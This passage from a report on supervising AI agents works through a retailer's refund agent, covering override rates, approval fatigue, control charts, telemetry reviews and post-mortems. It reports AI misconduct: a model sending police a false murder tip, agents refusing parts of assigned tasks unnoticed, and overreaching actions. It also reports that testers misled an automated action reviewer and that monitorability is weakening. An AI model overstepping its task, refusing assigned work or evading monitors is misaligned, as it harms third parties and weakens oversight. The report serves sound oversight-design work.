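*EduPanel* (2026) measured both s and f in this way, using an AI system that assesses teaching videos. Human experts checked a mixture of correct outputs and planted errors, and they caught 44% of the errors while disagreeing with 10% of the correct outputs. If reviewers with these abilities checked an agent that was wrong 3% of the time, they would override 0.03 × 0.44 + 0.97 × 0.10 = 11% of its proposals. Nearly nine in ten of those overrides would reject correct proposals. More than half the agent's errors would still get through, even though a manager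 might take the 11% override rate as a sign of healthy scepticism.

Results from planted errors also depend on which errors the testers choose. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the AI reviewers together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. How the planted errors compare with those in real papers remains unknown. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but the retailer should still plant some refunds with missing evidence, as well as some with an obviously wrong amount.

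Mishandled planted errors can cause harm. A planted refund must never result in a payment, so the payment system has to recognise it after the reviewer decides, without revealing it beforehand. The retailer should use invented customers, because using a real customer's name could leave a false suspicion of fraud on that person's account. It must also exclude planted cases from its ordinary figures. Otherwise, if it planted 40 in one week and reviewers caught them all, the override rate would rise from 3% to 4.9%.

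There is also an ethical objection to deceiving staff. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that tests take place, explain why, and keep only the timing secret. This may make them more careful than usual, which would bias the measurement but hardly harm the retailer. Reviewers would have more reason to object if the retailer used the results to discipline them. A reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors has about a 9% chance of catching at most one of five planted ones, so such a small test can't fairly identify a careless reviewer. The results are more useful for deciding whether the whole team has too many cases or too little information.

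### Approval fatigue among users of coding agents

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so their override rate happens to match the refund reviewers'. Its earlier figure, from March 2026, was 93%. Anthropic argues that the 97% rate suggests many users click without reading. But careful users would also approve safe, routine commands, and Anthropic says most prompts probably concern these.

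The override rate could hardly reveal inattention in this setting. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. If users rejected every dangerous command, those rejections would account for 0.1 percentage points of the 3% rejection rate. If users caught 13.6%, as paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the contribution would be about 0.014 points, and nobody would notice the difference. Most rejections must have other causes, such as a user wanting the agent to try a different approach.

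The experiment is better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Testers caught it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 prompts. If refund reviewers' catch rate fell as sharply while the agent's error rate stayed constant, correct overrides would drop by about 70%, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the agent had improved. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had gone through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

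In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who decided on each action individually caught about 60% of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, over four times the share caught in Anthropic's test. They approved the other 96 (40.3%). The two tests used different tasks and bad actions, so neither figure is a safe assumption for another organisation's reviewers.

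Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Anthropic infers that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also contains many decisions, any of which might be wrong, and users lose little by rejecting it because the agent hasn't started work. In the formula, q is probably higher for plans, and perhaps s is too.

Interviews offer some support for Anthropic's explanation. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Many put effort into planning with the agent to reduce later repairs, but they rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the result, some skimmed it, treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, or accepted passing tests as proof that the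 code was correct. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, judged that the lines "looked legit", and shipped it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can check, and also found signs of automation bias. Their sample is too small to show how common the habits are, but it suggests that an override rate for individual actions omits much of developers' supervision, including writing instructions and correcting plans.

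Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that automatic approval becomes more common as users gain experience. Automatically approved actions drop out of the override rate's denominator, leaving only the actions that people still choose to check. Interruptions also become more common with experience, but they don't always indicate errors. Users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had the help they needed in 7%.

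A more informative pair of figures in the study covers August to December 2025, when the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 and Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rise in successes makes it more likely that interventions fell because the agent improved than because staff were fatigued. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so human checks would make the evidence stronger.

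In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overestimate their own diligence, so the real figures may be worse. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

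Missing or uninformative prompts, as well as careless reviewers, can cause a low catch rate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do (some reports involved both). Reading prompts more carefully would not have helped those users. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any command.

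### When more escalation catches less

If reviewers pay less attention as requests increase, escalating more actions can make review less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the safest escalation rate is therefore below 100%. A reviewer who has approved 300 harmless actions is likely to approve a malicious one too, but could read each request properly if there were only five.

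Suppose the retailer lowers its limit, so that reviewers see 4,000 refunds instead of 2,000. If 5% are still wrongful, reviewers see about 200 wrongful refunds instead of 100. But if the extra work reduces their catch rate from 61% to 25%, they stop only about 50, down from 61. The catch rate in this example is invented, and the retailer would have to measure its own. Smaller refunds might also be wrong less often, which would make the extra reviews even less worthwhile.

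Attackers could exploit the same weakness. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries. An average catch rate would then overstate how many attacks reviewers catch, because attackers would strike when reviewers were least attentive.

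### Overridden drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for much longer. Their prescribing software warns doctors about possible dangers, such as drug interactions, and a doctor can override the warning and prescribe anyway. Overriding a warning lets the prescription go ahead, so it is equivalent to the retailer's reviewer approving a refund rather than overriding the agent. A high override rate in a hospital therefore corresponds to a low one for an agent.

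*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 alerts about drug interactions in primary care practices between 2009 and 2011. Doctors accepted 40% of them and overrode the rest. Researchers reviewed a sample of 496 overrides from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be risky for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of them. Researchers reviewed 289 of these overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate.

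Doctors overrode most alerts in both studies, but most of the overrides were right in one study and wrong in the other. The studies used different criteria and samples, which may account for part of the gap. Nobody could tell from the override rates alone which doctors were dismissing useless warnings and which were ignoring useful ones. To find out, the researchers had to read patients' records, the equivalent of re-reviewing approved refunds.

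The kidney study also offers a rough test of IMDA's advice about outliers. The 25 prescribers who overrode the most alerts had an override rate of 95.0%, compared with 78.9% for the others, but their overrides were only slightly less likely to be appropriate. An unusual rate is therefore a reason to review someone's cases, but it is a poor basis for judging the person.

Doctors are often right to override alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 hospital alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts may be higher. A doctor who ignored every alert in that sample would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that override rates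 can exceed 90%, and that repeated false alarms can turn overriding into a habit.

The retailer creates similar conditions when it sends reviewers 2,000 refunds, about 1,900 of which are fine. Telling reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to help for long. It seems more promising to remove harmless cases from the queue, as the automated check in the £200 proposal would.

### What happens when a rate becomes a target

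Suppose a manager reads IMDA's warning about low override rates and requires reviewers to override at least 5%. The reviewers then need 40 more overrides a week, and the quickest way to get them is to refuse or reduce honest refunds. The rate reaches 5% because f has risen, while the wrongful refunds still get through. A maximum would lead reviewers near the limit to approve claims they doubted.

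Other measures are just as easy to manipulate. A team can lower its escalation rate by telling the agent to refer fewer doubtful claims. Reviewers can meet a minimum review time by leaving a case open while they do something else, and a department can reduce later reversals by making it harder to complain. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text if the software requires a written reason for each approval.

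Reviewers' satisfaction is a bad target too. Jarmak cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which 199 people received help from an AI. Making them think before they could accept its answer reduced over-reliance, while explanations of the answer did not. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. An organisation that chose its approval screen by reviewers' ratings would probably reject the design that best reduced over-reliance.

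Catch rates on planted errors are harder to fake, but reviewers may learn what the planted cases look like and catch all of them while missing real ones. The retailer can guard against this by changing the planted errors regularly and comparing the catch rates with the results of re-review. It should also avoid attaching bonuses or penalties to any single rate, so staff have less reason to distort the figures.

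### Which measures to read together

The retailer can interpret its continuous, easy-to-collect measures by also checking a small sample of cases carefully. The same pattern in the log can have a reassuring or a worrying explanation, depending on what is in the sample.

| Pattern in the log | Likely explanation if the sample contains few errors | Likely explanation if it contains many |
|---|---|---|
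| Override rate and review time both fall | The agent has improved, and reviewers need less time | Reviewers have stopped reading closely |
| Override rate rises | Reviewers are catching a worse agent's errors, or rejecting more good refunds | The agent is getting worse faster than reviewers can respond |
| Queue delay rises and review time falls | Reviewers are working faster without missing more | The backlog is making reviewers rush |
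| Escalation rate falls | The agent is handling more cases correctly, or customers are claiming less | Customers are avoiding the limit, or the agent has become overconfident |

When the override rate rises, the retailer also has to re-examine rejected refunds, because a sample of approvals won't include honest customers whom reviewers turned away. When the escalation rate falls, the retailer has to sample the requests that the agent completed alone.

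## The telemetry review and how often to hold it

A telemetry review is a meeting in which people compare an agent's recent records with what the organisation expected when it approved the agent, then decide whether to change the agent's limits. Without one, the retailer could collect override rates and re-reviewed cases for a year without ever acting on them.

Live alerting and audits use the same records as the telemetry review, but for other purposes. Live alerting is software that watches for specific events, such as an attempt to pay £300 without approval, and notifies someone or stops the agent within seconds. An audit checks whether the organisation followed its own rules, including whether it held its telemetry reviews and carried out their decisions. Auditors should be independent of the team that runs the agent, whereas the agent owner should take part in the telemetry review. IMDA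 uses "audit" more loosely for any regular check that a system performs as expected, so some of what it calls auditing is what this report calls telemetry review.

Someone has to decide in advance what an alert should look for. The repeated £49 claims would not have set off an alert, because each refund was within the rules. But someone looking at a chart of claim sizes in a review meeting might ask why so many customers want exactly £49.

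### A weekly meeting for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer holds its review every Monday. The refunds manager attends as the agent's owner, along with an engineer who knows what changed during the week, one of the reviewers, and a fraud analyst from another team. The reviewer can describe problems that don't appear in the log, such as a screen that hides the customer's history.

The review includes an analyst because the people responsible for a problem may underestimate it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic lists actions its models took on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form, and judges that they had minimal real-world impact. On the day Anthropic published it, Philadelphia police announced that one of the company's models had sent them a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police said such cases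 "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The meeting starts with a check that the records are complete. The engineer compares the refunds in the agent's log with the payments in the retailer's accounts, and any payment missing from the log is discussed first. IMDA recommends making records of failures impossible to delete. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest that each log entry include a code calculated from the entry before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. They also advise protecting a copy of the latest code elsewhere, because someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite it from the start.

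IMDA advises organisations to decide what they need records for before choosing what to log, and to give priority to high-risk actions such as payments. For each refund, the retailer needs to log the customer's message, the order record the agent retrieved, every tool call, the versions of the model and prompt, and any reviewer's decision. If it logged only the final payment, staff couldn't tell whether the agent misread the policy or looked up the wrong order.

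The group then compares the week's figures with thresholds that it agreed beforehand.

| Measure | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, normally 3% | Below 1.9% or above 4.1% | Re-review 100 extra cases within two days |
| Escalation rate, normally 20% | Below 18.8% or above 21.2% | Compare claim sizes and the agent's referrals with earlier weeks |
| Queue delay | Above one working day | Add reviewers or send them fewer cases |
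| Wrongful refunds in a random 100 that the agent paid alone | Three or more | Find the common cause and tighten the relevant limit |
| Payments missing from the log | One | Pause payments until an engineer explains the gap |

IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. Less serious alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while more serious ones may justify halting the agent until a person has looked at the case.

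The group can keep the current limits, tighten them, propose loosening them, pause the agent or retire it. Tightening should take effect at once. Loosening usually removes a confirmation step, so the group should only propose it and leave the decision to the release gate. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, and does not count evidence from one class as evidence about another. Six months of accurate parcel refunds would therefore not justify letting the agent issue store credit.

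Pausing the agent is hard because staff would have to take over the 8,000 requests a week that it completes alone. At four minutes each, these would take 533 hours a week, which is the work of about 18 people with 30 hours each for casework. IMDA also warns that staff may forget how to do work that agents have taken over. The retailer should therefore be able to pause one type of claim at a time, and should have staff handle some ordinary requests every week to keep in practice.

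Retiring the agent makes sense when its errors and supervision cost more than it saves. The owner should then switch it off and revoke its permissions, so that nobody can restart it later with access to payments.

### Which cases to read

At the meeting, the group should read some cases flagged by an alert, a complaint or a member of staff, along with a random sample of unflagged cases. If it reads only flagged cases, it will learn more about problems it already knows about and may never see a new one.

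A purely random sample, by contrast, may contain very few errors. In an example from Jarmak, a random sample of 100 items includes only two defective ones, so a checker who overlooked one would appear to miss half of all defects. The retailer can add cases from risky groups, such as new accounts, and weight the results as before.

The retailer might read 250 cases a week, made up of 50 flagged cases, 100 randomly chosen refunds that reviewers approved, and 100 randomly chosen requests that the agent completed alone. Staff read them before the meeting, where they discuss only the ones that look wrong.

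Suppose a new fault causes 50 wrong refunds a week among the 8,000 requests that the agent completes alone. A random 100 of these requests will include at least one of the wrong refunds with probability

1 − (1 − 50/8,000)^100 ≈ 47%.

If the reviewer recognises the error in the sample, the retailer will find the fault after about two weeks on average, by which time the agent will have paid about 107 wrong refunds. If the retailer instead read 400 cases once every four weeks, it would have a 92% chance of finding the fault at the next review, but the average number of wrong refunds would rise to about 218. Spreading the same amount of reading over more meetings therefore roughly halves the number of wrong refunds.

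### A control chart for the override rate

Some weeks will have more overrides than others even if nothing has changed. A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that show how far chance alone would usually move it. For a share p of n cases, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). With an override rate of 3% and 2,000 reviewed cases, that gives:

√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.38%

Limits set three standard deviations either side of 3% are about 1.9% and 4.1%, so a normal week has between 38 and 82 overrides. If nothing has changed, the rate will fall outside the limits in about one week in 300. Limits of two standard deviations would detect changes sooner, but they would cause a false alarm about once every 20 weeks, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

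| True override rate | Expected overrides a week | Chance of crossing a limit in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 35% |
| 3% (no change) | 60 | 0.3% |
| 3.5% | 70 | 7% |
| 4% | 80 | 38% |
| 5% | 100 | 97% |

The chart detects a jump to 5% almost at once, but a rise to 3.5% could easily go unnoticed for three months. Combining four weeks of data narrows the limits to 2.4% and 3.6%, which makes small changes easier to see but means waiting longer for each result.

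A week with 30 overrides needs an explanation as much as a week with 90, though a manager may take the lower figure as good news. The count may have fallen because reviewers stopped reading or because a software update started recording modified refunds as approved. The earlier re-review suggested that the agent proposes about 99 wrongful refunds a week, of which reviewers catch 60. If they catch only 30 and the agent hasn't changed, wrongful payments rise from about 39 to 69 a week. In a week with 90 overrides, the agent may have got worse while reviewers are still catching its mistakes.

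The limits describe how the process behaved in the period used to set them, so if reviewers were already careless then, similar carelessness later would fall within the limits. Recalculating the limits every month would also hide a slow decline, because the limits would fall with it.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent. If one courier loses a van and 40 related claims arrive together, reviewers may reject all of them or none, and the rate will vary more than the formula predicts. The retailer should compare the formula's predictions with how much the rate varied in past weeks. It must also recalculate the limits when volume changes. In a quiet week with 500 reviewed cases, the limits would be 0.7% and 5.3%.

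Charts for individual reviewers are much less useful. If a reviewer handles 100 cases a week, the chart's lower limit is below zero, so they could approve everything without crossing it. A reviewer with a true override rate of 3% would have no overrides in about 5% of weeks. In a team of 20 such reviewers, about one would have no overrides in a typical week by chance.

The override rate can stay steady while the agent gets worse, and a single disastrous payment would hardly change it. The group should use the chart to decide when to look harder, but still read its sample even in weeks when every figure is normal.

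### Review calendars in use

Organisations rarely publish how often they hold such reviews, but Dayos, the automation company that sorts its IT tickets into tiers, is an exception. IMDA reports that a designated reviewer there does a "biweekly" check (probably every two weeks) of a cross-section of the tickets closed without an engineer. For each action, the agent records how it classified the ticket, its reasoning and a confidence score.

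This is a real agent's review schedule, but IMDA doesn't report how many tickets the reviewer reads or how many mistakes they find. IMDA cautions elsewhere that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the reviewer should check what happened to the user's account as well as read the explanation.

*Governance Cadence* (2026), part of a framework for agents in financial firms, sets out a much slower calendar. It is a template and includes no evidence that firms use it.

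| Review | Length | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 2–4 hours | Data policies, new and inactive agents, incidents, access rights |
| Twice a year | Half a day | Risk categories, deployments and rollbacks, testing, training, suppliers |
| Yearly | A full day, with executives | The whole governance model, regulation, budget, overall risk |

Under the template, each subject has an owner, and firms keep quarterly minutes for seven years and annual assessments for ten. That should help a firm show examiners what it did. However, the quarterly checklist doesn't include reading a sample of agents' decisions, so a firm could complete it without discovering that an agent was paying false claims.

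The template also shows how quickly a calendar can become outdated. Its February 2026 version has firms check themselves against the 2011 guidance on model risk, which US regulators replaced that April. A firm that looked at regulation only in its December review could have kept using the old guidance for eight months.

AI laboratories review their own agents much more often, mostly with software. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI uses a model to review its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes after they end. The model checks the agents' tool calls and reasoning for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI says less than 0.1% of this activity goes unmonitored.

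Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic after-the-fact monitoring of its staff's Claude Code use, separate monitoring of proposed code changes, and informal monitoring by staff as they work. By the August report, a second automated stage was filtering out false alarms and sending about 50 records a week to researchers, but the monitoring still didn't cover all of the company's agents.

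Public reporting is slower. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and has started to add separate reports in between. Thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for disclosing misaligned model behaviour, along with six reports on the previous six months.

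AWS recommends reviews but doesn't set a schedule for them. Its *Appendix A*, an index of recommended practices, gives anomaly detection a high risk rating and regular permission audits a medium one, but lists no interval for either.

None of these organisations reports comparing different intervals. An organisation can still set a sensible interval based on the loss it is willing to bear. If the retailer will accept £7,500 of undetected wrong refunds, and a plausible fault costs 50 × £50 = £2,500 a week, it has three weeks to find and fix the fault. If a fix takes one week, reviews should be no more than two weeks apart, and closer together if a single review is likely to miss the fault, as the sampling example suggests.

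### How much people can review

Reviews use the same staff time as the approvals they are meant to check. The refund agent's 2,000 weekly approval requests take 133 hours at four minutes each, and reading the 250 sampled cases takes another 17. Together they fill the 150 hours that the five reviewers have, at 30 hours each.

A fully booked team can't keep up in practice, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In a standard model with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait is

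review time × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that is booked. With four-minute reviews, the wait is 16 minutes at 80%, 36 minutes at 90% and 6.6 hours at 99%. Several reviewers who share a queue have shorter waits, but these also rise steeply as the team approaches its limit.

Absences make matters worse. If one of the five reviewers is on leave for three weeks, the other four can handle 1,800 requests a week by doing only approvals, and a backlog of 600 builds up by the time the fifth returns. The full team can then clear it in just over two weeks if it keeps skipping the sampled cases. If it resumes them, it has no time to reduce the backlog.

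Reviewers may prevent a backlog by reading faster, in which case the shortage will cause missed errors instead of delays. The retailer could hire a sixth reviewer, which would lower the booked share to 83%, or use an automated check to send reviewers fewer harmless refunds. Cutting the sample would be cheaper in the short run, but the retailer would lose its best way to tell whether the reviewers are coping.

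At a laboratory's scale, people can read only a tiny fraction of the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had reached real systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million. At four minutes each, these would have taken one person more than 300 years of full-time work, and Anthropic had Claude review them instead.

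### The argument for periodic review

The case for holding regular reviews depends on four claims:

1. The agent's behaviour, or the way people use it, changes after release.
2. The agent's records reveal the change.
3. The people who read the records notice it.
4. They act before it does too much harm.

A review achieves little if any of these four conditions fails. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, reviews would deal with only about 41% of harmful changes.

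The claim that behaviour changes after release is the easiest to defend. The retailer could freeze the model, prompt and tools, and rerun the same tests every night to check that the agent still gives the same answers. This would detect most changes in the agent sooner than a meeting would, but it would miss changes in customers' behaviour, because the test cases would stay the same while customers learned to claim £49.

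Records can also miss problems because logging itself has failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off Anthropic's filters for biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rated its models. The setting also turned off the logging of flagged messages, so none reached a reviewer. Anyone who checked the number of flagged messages would have seen zero and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. These were chats rather than agents' actions, but an agent's log could fail in the same way. To guard against this, the retailer can submit a harmless test case every week that should trigger an alert, and investigate if none appears.

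Records can also be complete but hard to search. Anthropic's first search for models that had reached the internet covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, discovered a set of relevant transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. The wider search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious, which suggests that people can get a reliable answer from records if they search enough of them.

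Catching misbehaving agents may become harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors do this are weakening, some faster than they expected. However, their work at the UK's AI Security Institute concerns the most advanced models, and the retailer can still compare its agent's actions with payment records, whatever the agent writes in its reasoning.

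People may stop noticing problems in a weekly meeting if it becomes as routine as clicking "approve". According to Webull, Anthropic's August report describes agents that refused parts of an assigned task, which their operators did not notice until a manual review three days later. This is evidence that people overlook problems while supervising and that a deliberate review can find them.

Software may notice more than people do. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, as well as others they had not. But employees report only what they happen to see, so matching their reports is a low standard. The retailer could test its review by planting a few known errors in the sample and counting how many the group finds.

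The claim about acting in time is the weakest of the four. Anthropic's model submitted the false murder tip on 18 July 2026, while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Evidence of the problem had been in the logs since the first night, but nobody had read them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident.

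Organisations can move faster once they know about a problem. Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents from its tests on 30 July, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes changes it had already made by 31 August. A month is reasonable for redesigning how a company runs its tests, but far too long for fixing a fault that pays out money every day.

### The case for automatic enforcement

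Suppose a fault makes the refund agent issue 50 duplicate refunds a week. If the fault begins just after a monthly review, the agent will issue about 200 of them before the next review, and more while the retailer prepares a fix. A rule in the payment system that refuses a second refund on the same order would block all of these.

Such a rule also applies consistently to all 10,000 requests, whatever the hour. Staff can test it thoroughly. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues sent their rule-based control layer 40,040 requests, many of them at the same time, without a failure. A rule written in advance also takes effect even when people in a meeting might excuse a bad result because the agent is popular or the team is busy.

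Automatic enforcement can also handle risks that are hard to write as fixed rules. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested the model that approves or denies risky actions by OpenAI's coding agent. It stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far in pursuing its task, and 99.3% of those with planted instructions to run malicious code or leak data. The model also ends a session after repeated denials.

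A supporter of automatic enforcement could go further and argue that reviewers find only what they know how to look for, and that all of this can be turned into rules. If so, each useful meeting should reduce the need for the next.

That is largely right about known faults. When a fault can do serious damage within days, the retailer should build a limit that stops it, since even weekly meetings would come too late. But automatic limits can't show whether they are the right limits. If the retailer's monthly limit per customer blocks a refund to an honest customer who has received three broken lamps, the system has worked as designed, and its log will record one more blocked refund. Someone has to read such cases and decide how many honest customers the retailer is willing to turn away to stop a given number of false claims.

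Mohsenzadegan and colleagues accept this division of labour. Their software applies policies that an organisation has already chosen, and people remain responsible for those policies. In their test on European and Austrian rules, a general-purpose language model agreed with the human judges more closely than the software did. The software was too cautious, which the researchers discovered only because they had asked people to judge the cases. In the same way, a periodic review shows when live limits are too strict.

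Teams also need telemetry reviews to check that enforcement still works. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its automated reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also checks only requests to act outside the sandbox, so a model could do harm inside the sandbox unobserved. OpenAI therefore continues to track how often the reviewer approves, rejects and delays actions, how often users override it, and which commands it flags most. The retailer should likewise have someone try each month to make a £51 refund without approval, even though the rule has never failed.

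### Events that should trigger a review at once

Some events shouldn't wait for the next meeting. Planned changes already go through the release gate, so the list mainly concerns things that nobody planned:

- The agent makes a payment that a limit should have blocked, or one that is missing from its log.
- The override rate crosses either control limit, or alerts that normally appear every day stop.
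- The supplier changes the model without notice.
- Claims cluster just below a limit, or many new accounts make similar claims.
- The queue grows so long that reviewers can't read each case properly.
- Someone uses the stop procedure, even if the alarm turns out to be false.
- A customer, courier, bank or police force reports something that the retailer's own records did not reveal.
- Another organisation reports a serious failure with the same model or tool.

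The first event justifies pausing payments before anyone meets, because the retailer no longer knows which of its limits work. For most of the other events, the owner and an engineer can review the evidence the same day and decide whether to call the full group.

Staff also need an easy way to raise concerns that no threshold covers. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI is introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The retailer could let any reviewer call an immediate review without first proving that the agent is at fault.

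A trigger is useful only if someone sees the alert it sends. Novaknown reports that the police system sent an email about the false murder tip, but it went to spam. The retailer should send urgent alerts to a named person on duty, require that person to acknowledge them, and pass them to a deputy after 15 minutes without a reply. If neither responds, the payment tool should switch off until somebody does.

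## Retrospectives that examine governance as well as the fault

After an agent does something wrong, engineers usually hold a technical post-mortem to find out why it happened and how to repair the fault, for example with a corrected prompt or a rollback. A governance retrospective covers who allowed the agent to have that ability, what evidence they relied on, and why no check caught the problem. It should lead to a change in the risk brief, the release gate, a threshold or a permission.

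Repairing the fault comes first, because the losses continue until someone does it. Deciding whether a limit was reasonable takes longer, and by then the agent is working again and people have lost interest. The same group can do both in one meeting, as long as it stays to review the limit after dealing with the repair.

### Where the method comes from

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, defines a post-mortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up actions. Google's teams decide in advance which events require one. Common triggers are any loss of data, a release that an engineer had to roll back, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person found the problem by hand. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for one.

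Google's post-mortems are blameless, which means the writers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. Google does this because people who expect punishment hide problems. It credits the practice with reducing its outages but gives no figures.

The business theorist Chris Argyris distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people change their methods to reach an existing goal, and in double-loop learning they change the goal itself. *What is Double-Loop Learning?* explains the difference with a thermostat. Keeping a room at the set temperature is single-loop, while asking whether the setting is right would be double-loop. For the refund agent, rewriting the prompt to make the model follow the refund policy is single-loop learning, and asking whether the agent should pay £120 without a person's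 approval is double-loop learning.

Argyris (1977), in *Double loop learning in organizations*, held that this kind of learning requires people to open their assumptions, norms and objectives to challenge, and to have opposing ideas to compare. He thought older and more successful organisations found this especially hard because they had buried their deeper disagreements early on. An agent with a good record may create the same difficulty, since after a year of accurate refunds few people will remember why the limit was set at its current level.

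Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP that helps identify which assumptions to challenge. In this model, accidents result from inadequate control and can happen even when every part works as designed. People, rules and machines form levels, and each level sets limits on the one below and receives feedback from it. Whoever sets the limits acts on a belief about what is happening below, and that belief may be out of date.

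The refunds manager controls the agent through its limits, gets feedback from override rates and sampled cases, and has a belief about how often the agent makes mistakes. An investigator using Leveson's approach would ask whether the limits were adequate and took effect, whether the feedback arrived, and whether the belief was still true. All three traditions predate today's AI agents, so the argument for using them here is by analogy.

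### The questions, in order

1. **What happened, and what did it cost?** Build a timeline from the logs, including when each person could first have known.
2. **Which permission made it possible?** Name the tool, limit or default setting.
3. **Who granted that permission, and on what evidence?** Find the risk brief and the release record. If neither exists, that is a finding.
4. **Was the evidence still valid on the day?** The model, the customers or the volume of work may have changed since.
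5. **Which checks should have caught it, and why did each one fail?** A check that people carried out and that missed the fault needs a different remedy from one that nobody carried out.
6. **Where else could it happen?** Look for other agents with the same permission and for earlier incidents that resemble this one.
7. **What will change, who will change it, and by when?**

The retrospective examines the permission before the checks because a group that starts with the checks tends to take the permission for granted and add one more safeguard at the end of the process. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) describes this as a common flaw in Google's own post-mortems and recommends fixing a problem at the earliest point possible.

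Each change from the retrospective needs an owner and a date. If the group decides to change nothing, it should record who accepted the risk. Wording affects whether anyone finishes the work. Lunney and colleagues want every action to start with a verb, be narrow, and make clear when it is complete. "Look into model updates" starts with a verb, but it is too broad and doesn't make clear when the work is complete. "Make the payment system restore the £50 limit whenever the model version changes" meets all three criteria, and a tester can check it in a minute.

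### The refund agent's 150 wrongful refunds

Suppose the retailer has raised the refund agent's limit to £200, with an automated check that compares each claim with the courier's records. Two months later, engineers move the agent to a newer version of the supplier's model. The refund policy allows a full refund on a late order worth up to £50, but only the delivery charge on a more expensive one. The old model followed this policy, but the new one refunds both in full. The automated check finds nothing wrong because the courier's records confirm that the parcels were late.

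The agent makes 50 wrongful refunds a week, averaging £90 each, until somebody preparing for the third weekly telemetry review notices one in the random sample. By then the retailer has paid 150 of them, totalling £13,500.

A technical post-mortem would compare the two versions and conclude that the new model fails to apply one sentence of the policy. The engineers would roll back that afternoon, rewrite the sentence, add late orders of different values to the regression tests, and release the new model once it passed. This repair would probably prevent the same fault from returning. But the next model might misapply a different sentence, and the repair would not help the retailer discover that in less than three weeks.

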